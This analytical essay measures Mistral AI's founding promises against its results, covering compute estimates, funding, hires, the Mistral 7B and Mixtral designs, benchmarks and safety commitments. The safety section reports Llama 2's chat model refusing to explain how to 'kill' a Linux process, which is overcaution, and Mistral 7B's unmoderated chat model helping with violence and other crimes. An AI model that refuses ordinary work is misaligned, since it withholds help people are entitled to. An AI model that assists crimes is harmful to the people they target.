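3. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for training compute, 6ND, becomes 120N². Dividing 4.8 × 10²⁴ by 120 and taking the square root gives 200 billion parameters, and so 4 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over four times as much. OpenAI trained it in 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Mistral's planned cluster would have needed about 13 months to train it.

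With these chips, the founders aimed to beat Google's Bard and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, by the end of 2023, but they did not expect to match GPT-4. They expected to need another 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 to train models better than GPT-4. They put GPT-4's cost at "a few hundred million dollars", which is plausible but perhaps slightly low, since *Report on frontier model training* estimates half a billion.

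The cluster was better suited to the small models the founders wanted. It could have trained Meta's largest LLaMA model in about ten days, leaving plenty of time for experiments and other models.

### Was a 10 to 100 times efficiency gain realistic?

If the founders' know-how made training 10 to 100 times more efficient, 90 days on the cluster would have been equivalent to between 4.8 × 10²⁵ and 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the lower figure is more than twice GPT-4's compute, so the founders would hardly have needed another 200 million to beat GPT-4. The two claims may be compatible because the founders were comparing themselves with "public methods", and OpenAI probably had efficient unpublished methods of its own.

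Known savings from the founders' earlier work are much smaller:

- By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with about 46 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter would have matched Gopher with half the compute.
- LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 with about a quarter of the training compute.
- Somebody who could skip all of Meta's experiments for LLaMA would save a factor of about four.

The methods behind the first two savings were already public in spring 2023, so they gave Mistral no advantage over other developers using them. Better data and unpublished techniques might have provided one, but the founders gave no measurements.

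Mistral's later models do not suggest a tenfold gain either. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half as much as GPT-4. Even if the two models were equally good, that would be only a twofold gain. The estimate is imprecise, but Epoch AI based it on the cost of training and the price of renting chips, not on the model's test scores. According to Smith at Sifted, Mistral's first model needed nearly 50% less computing power than comparable models, but that was for running the model, not training it. The founders very likely did know how to avoid expensive mistakes, but a tenfold gain was probably an exaggeration, and there is no good evidence for a hundredfold one.

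### What the founders promised about safety

The founders first used safety as an argument against closed models. They wrote that businesses could not use a secret model where errors would be dangerous, because nobody could inspect it to guarantee that its outputs were safe. They expected openness to help Mistral in critical industries, especially health and "the dual", which presumably means technology with both civilian and military uses. Access to the weights lets outsiders test a model more thoroughly, but it cannot guarantee safe outputs, because nobody can yet work out from the weights everything a large model will do.

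Near the end of Mistral AI's memo, the founders called safety one of the company's "North stars". They promised to release models in stages and to give early access to a "red team", a group that looks for harmful behaviour, so that Mistral could correct what the team found. The founders intended these steps to ensure that people could use the models only for purposes "aligned with our values".

No developer can ensure that for a model with open weights. Anyone can download the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it for something else. Stock's point that nobody can cut off access to public weights applies to criminals as much as to banks. Mistral could keep some control over API-only models by blocking users, and over licensed weights by putting conditions in the contracts.

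Staged release is still useful because a developer can fix problems before the weights are out. Franzen reported that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing for Large 4 with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publication. But staged release does not let a developer fix problems found later in copies that people have already downloaded.

The founders left out most of what an investor would need to judge the promise. They did not explain which uses went against their values, who would be in the red team, whether it would be independent, or which findings would stop a release. They mentioned the technology's "dangers" only once, in brackets, while arguing that Europe needed its own developer. They did not discuss cyberattacks, help with making weapons, or how Mistral would respond if somebody misused a released model.

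## The first money, team and models, measured against the plan

### The seed round

On 13 June 2023 Mistral announced that it had raised €105 million in a seed round, a company's first sizeable sale of shares to investors. It had no product and had hired its first employees only days earlier. The Decoder called the deal the largest seed round in European history and reported a valuation of €240 million. The investors bought about 44% of Mistral if that figure included the new money, or about 30% if it didn't.

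Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm, led the round. SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania* lists the other backers, including the Belgian holding company Sofina, the investment arms of JCDecaux and Exor, and several European venture funds. Three businessmen also invested: Xavier Niel, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping company CMA CGM.

Fortune reported that Samuelian-Werve persuaded Lightspeed to lead the round, and other investors followed, often after he had introduced them. "Everyone who was in the mix heard about it through him," Lightspeed's Paul Murphy recalled. Lightspeed's two-day decision is a little less surprising given that a successful founder was vouching for the team.

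The founders had counted on investors who owned content to help with training text, and some of their backers did have media holdings. Niel was a part-owner of *Le Monde*, and Exor controlled the publisher of *La Repubblica*. Another backer, CMA CGM, later became a customer.

The round easily covered the computers in the founders' plan. Renting 1,536 H100 chips for a year is about 13.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed €3 an hour, that would cost about €40 million and leave €65 million for salaries, data and everything else.

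### The first fifteen employees

In their memo to investors, the founders wrote that they had already identified their first five employees, all experienced researchers from major technology companies, but they did not name them. Mensch later told the Assemblée nationale that about fifteen people, most of them researchers, had joined the three founders in France and England. He must have been describing a time after the founding, because the first hires came several weeks later.

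His number does fit the summer of 2023. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's first model. It has 18 authors, or 15 without the founders, listed alphabetically by first name, so the order doesn't show who did the most work.

Four of the 18 had also co-written the LLaMA paper: Lample, Lacroix, Thibaut Lavril and Marie-Anne Lachaux. The Llama 2 paper also lists Lavril and Lachaux as authors. Two more of the hires, Alexandre Sablayrolles and Pierre Stock, had done research at Meta, and Diego de las Casas had worked on Chinchilla with Mensch at DeepMind.

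Teven Le Scao, Thomas Wang and Lucile Saulnier had helped to create BLOOM, an open multilingual model built by a large international collaboration. The bibliography of *Efficient Large Language Models* (2023) includes BLOOM's long author list. At least eight of the fifteen had therefore worked on a large open model or at one of the founders' former employers. The founders could evidently hire such people, as they had told investors they could.

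Mensch told Fortune (2025) that he was still programming and doing research for the first four or five months. Mistral's paper on its second model listed 26 authors, including all 18 from the paper on its first. The company hired its 100th employee in September 2024 and had 200 by March 2025.

### Mistral 7B

Mistral released its first model on 27 September 2023. Mistral 7B is a transformer, the same general type of network as LLaMA, but its designers changed the part called attention to make the model cheaper to run. Attention lets a model use earlier text when predicting the next token:

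1. For each token, the model calculates three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to score how relevant each one is.
3. It turns the scores into proportions and adds up the earlier tokens' values in those proportions.

Each of Mistral 7B's 32 layers does this 32 times in parallel, in units called heads. The model keeps the keys and values in memory so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token, and the memory needed grows with the length of the text.

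Grouped-query attention reduces the memory needed to store keys and values. Each layer of Mistral 7B has 32 sets of queries but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by four sets of queries. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for a text of 8,192 tokens take up about 1.1 gigabytes instead of 4.3, so a server can handle more users at once.

Sliding-window attention limits each layer to the most recent tokens, in this case 4,096. Once the store of keys and values is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest one. Jiang and colleagues reported that this doubled the speed on texts of 16,000 tokens and cut the memory for stored keys and values eightfold on texts of 32,000. Older text can still influence the output indirectly, because the entry for a token 4,000 places back already contains information from the tokens before it. Over 32 layers, the theoretical reach is about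 131,000 tokens.

Neither technique was new, and Mistral soon dropped the sliding window. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) notes that version 0.2 of the chat model handled 32,000 tokens without it. Mistral's next model did the same but kept the eight shared sets of keys and values.

Mistral compared the model with Llama 2 13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters. The scores below come from the company's own tests, in a second run that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, published a few months later:

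| Test | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.7% | 81.0% |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 64.0% | 62.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.0% | 12.7% |

In the first paper, Mistral's researchers claimed a win on every test, but their lead on TriviaQA was only 0.3 points and disappeared in the second run. They acknowledged that a small model has less room to store facts. The large gains in mathematics and programming held up. In over 9,000 comparisons of anonymous answers from the two chat models, people preferred Mistral's about 55% of the time.

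The paper "Mistral 7B" does not give the amount of text Mistral used for training, the source of that text or the amount of compute the training took. Without this information, nobody outside the company can use the model to check the founders' claims about training efficiency.

Jiang and colleagues thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for help with their cluster, and also thanked the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy. The founders had planned to reserve their H100 chips only from September, so they probably trained most or all of the model on smaller or temporary capacity.

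Mistral published the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. It first distributed them by torrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. This is a cheap way to share a large file, but the publisher cannot withdraw it later.

### Mixtral and the race with GPT-3.5

Mixtral 8x7B followed in December 2023, also by torrent and under the same licence. It is a mixture of experts, a design the founders had mentioned in their plans. In each layer of an ordinary transformer, every token goes through attention and then a block of weights called a feedforward network. Each layer of Mixtral has eight of these blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through two of them.

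The router gives the eight experts a score each, keeps the two highest and converts them into proportions. If the top scores are 2 and 1, for example, the proportions are 73% and 27%. The model then runs those two experts and adds their outputs together in those proportions. In symbols, for a token represented by the numbers x:

y = Σ Softmax(Top2(x · W))ᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

W contains the router's weights and Eᵢ is the i-th expert. Softmax turns the experts' scores into proportions, with zero for the six rejected experts, so the model can skip them.

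The name Mixtral 8x7B suggests 56 billion parameters, but the eight experts share everything except the feedforward blocks. Based on the published dimensions, each expert has about 5.6 billion parameters across all layers, and the shared parts have about 1.6 billion. The total is 47 billion, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Mixtral therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter model, but a computer still has to hold all 47 billion in memory.

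The word "expert" is slightly misleading, because Jiang and colleagues looked for specialisation by subject and found almost none. The router assigned text about biology, text about philosophy and scientific papers to experts in much the same way. Its choices seemed to depend more on form. For example, it sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts.

The founders had promised to beat GPT-3.5 "by a large margin" by the end of 2023. Mistral published this comparison:

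| Test | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.2% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.32 | 8.30 |

Only the lead in programming is large. An independent ranking based on people's votes between anonymous answers also showed a small lead over GPT-3.5 on 22 December. Mixtral's chat model had 1,121 points and the best version of GPT-3.5 had 1,117, which implies that Mixtral would win about 50.6% of direct comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo had 1,243, which implies that Mixtral would beat it about a third of the time.

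Mixtral had the highest score of any open-weight model in that ranking, and it beat Llama 2 70B on most tests with less than a fifth as many active parameters. This was a remarkable result for a company eight months old, and matching GPT-3.5 with a model anyone could download mattered more to most developers than the margin. Mixtral's scores understate what the team could do, because Mistral had a stronger model that month, Mistral Medium, which it offered only through its API.

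### What happened to the other promises

Mistral raised money faster than its founders had planned. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral on its funding from the start, dates the €385 million Series A to December 2023 and a further €600 million to June 2024. The founders had hoped to bring "institutions and states" into the Series A by showing that their technology was safe and controllable. France's state investment bank took part, as did private investors such as the Californian fund Andreessen Horowitz, BNP Paribas and the software company Salesforce.

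| Promise in the memo | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard "by a large margin" | End of 2023 | Roughly level with GPT-3.5, clearly ahead in programming |
| Beat all open-source models | End of 2023 | Met with Mixtral |
| A helpful assistant that runs on a 16 GB laptop | Mid-2024 | Met early, with Mistral 7B |
| Handle images as well as text | Mid-2024 | Met in September 2024, with Pixtral |
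| Draw on millions of extra words of context | Mid-2024 | Not confirmed; Mistral Large 2 could take in 128,000 tokens in July 2024 |
| Raise 200 million | Third quarter of 2024 | €385 million in December 2023 |
| Give 1% of funding to an open-source foundation | No date | Not confirmed |
| Offer "the best technology" | Spring 2027 | Behind the leading closed models |

Whether Mistral 7B can run on a laptop, as promised, depends on how the user stores its weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 14.5 gigabytes, which leaves almost no memory for other programs on a 16-gigabyte machine. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up less than four gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The chat model scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, well below GPT-3.5, so it was a helpful but fairly limited assistant.

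Mistral's five main share sales add up to about €5.8 billion, so 1% for the foundation would now be about €58 million.

### Safety in practice

The founders had promised staged releases and early access for a red team, but the company released Mistral 7B's weights to everyone at the same time, including those of a chat version with no built-in moderation. Critics soon found that the chat version would help with violence and other crimes when asked, while competing chat models usually refused.

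Mistral replied that the chat model was a demonstration and that the company wanted to work with outside developers on guardrails. In a section on guardrails in the paper, published in October, Jiang and colleagues proposed a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, that told the model to avoid harmful content. With it, the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in their test, and its MT-Bench score fell only from 6.84 to 6.58.

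This was a reasonable tool for a business running a chatbot, but it couldn't stop a malicious user, who could leave the instruction out. The researchers described the guardrails as optional. They did not report how many of the 175 requests the model refused without the instruction, or test the instruction against users trying to get around it.

They had a fair point about excessive caution. Llama 2's chat model, running with its own safety instruction, refused on ethical grounds to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Mistral's model gave the correct command.

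Jiang and colleagues did not mention a red team in 2023. The first clear sign of the promised procedure came three years later, with Mistral Large 4. Boero (2026) reported in *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* that a public preview opened on 6 October 2026 and that Mistral planned to publish the weights on the 27th. Mistral published them on the 29th, after the period it had set aside for outside testing.

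Mistral has also given up some control over how customers use its models. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that, unlike some other companies, Mistral did not claim a right to oversee how the French armed forces ultimately used its products. He argued that the army had a democratic legitimacy that a company lacked, and that Mistral's duty was to explain how reliable the tools were. This differs from the founders' promise to ensure that people used the models only in line with Mistral's own values, though many people would agree that elected governments should decide such questions.

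By autumn 2026 several American developers were calling for a slower pace of development. Mensch disagreed, and Mistral had no plans to slow down. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for negligence by some competitors (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He accepted that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, could "do things that you do not expect". He said companies should contain and monitor them, and that Mistral gave its business customers monitoring systems. In October he also played down the more apocalyptic risks, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

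Monitoring is a sensible response to accidents in a company's own systems, but it does little about people who download the weights to misuse them, which is the risk particular to Mistral's way of releasing models. Mensch also has a commercial interest in the argument, because a slowdown would make it harder for Mistral to catch up. The day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model that didn't meet its safety standards, so the charge of negligence does not fit every case.

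### Mistral's position in late 2026

The founders wrote that Mistral would offer the best technology "within 4 years", or by around April 2027. It has far more money to pursue that goal than it did in 2023. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, almost 90 times the one reported for the seed round. Orrick called it the largest share sale ever by a European technology company.

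A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and Mistral can earn a lot without having the best model. In May, Mensch was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year and planned to spend the same amount on research and development. He testified that about 75% of sales were in Europe, but Nolan reported in August that 40% came from outside Europe. At least one figure is imprecise, or they measure different things.

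Large 4 is the best evidence on the technology. It is a mixture of experts like Mixtral, but about 20 times larger. It has a trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. Unlike Mistral's first two models, it has a custom licence.

In August, before Large 4 was released, Nolan judged Mistral's models uncompetitive with the leading American systems and with some Chinese ones. LeMagIT's *Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) put Large 4 close to the big Chinese models but unable to rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and named its running cost as its biggest weakness. That criticism is awkward for Mistral, whose founders promised the best ratio of quality to cost on the market. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, ranked France third in the world for AI models, behind the United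 States and China, but found the technology less spectacular than the publicity suggested.

Two days after the launch, Mensch said on French radio that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American companies. Journal du Net reported that he credited the new model's progress to much more computing power and expected Mistral to become far better at mathematics in the coming months. Even if Large 4 is only months behind, catching up within months would be much harder, because the American companies will keep improving and Mistral would have to progress faster than they do with less money and fewer chips. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was already far ahead of Large 4 in October's test of coding agents.

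Murphy had described a different aim a month earlier. He told Butcher that many business applications don't need a frontier model, and that Mistral could have raised another €10 billion to pursue one but "that's not the business strategy". Mensch still talks about catching up, but with less than five months left, Mistral is very unlikely to have the best technology by the founders' deadline.
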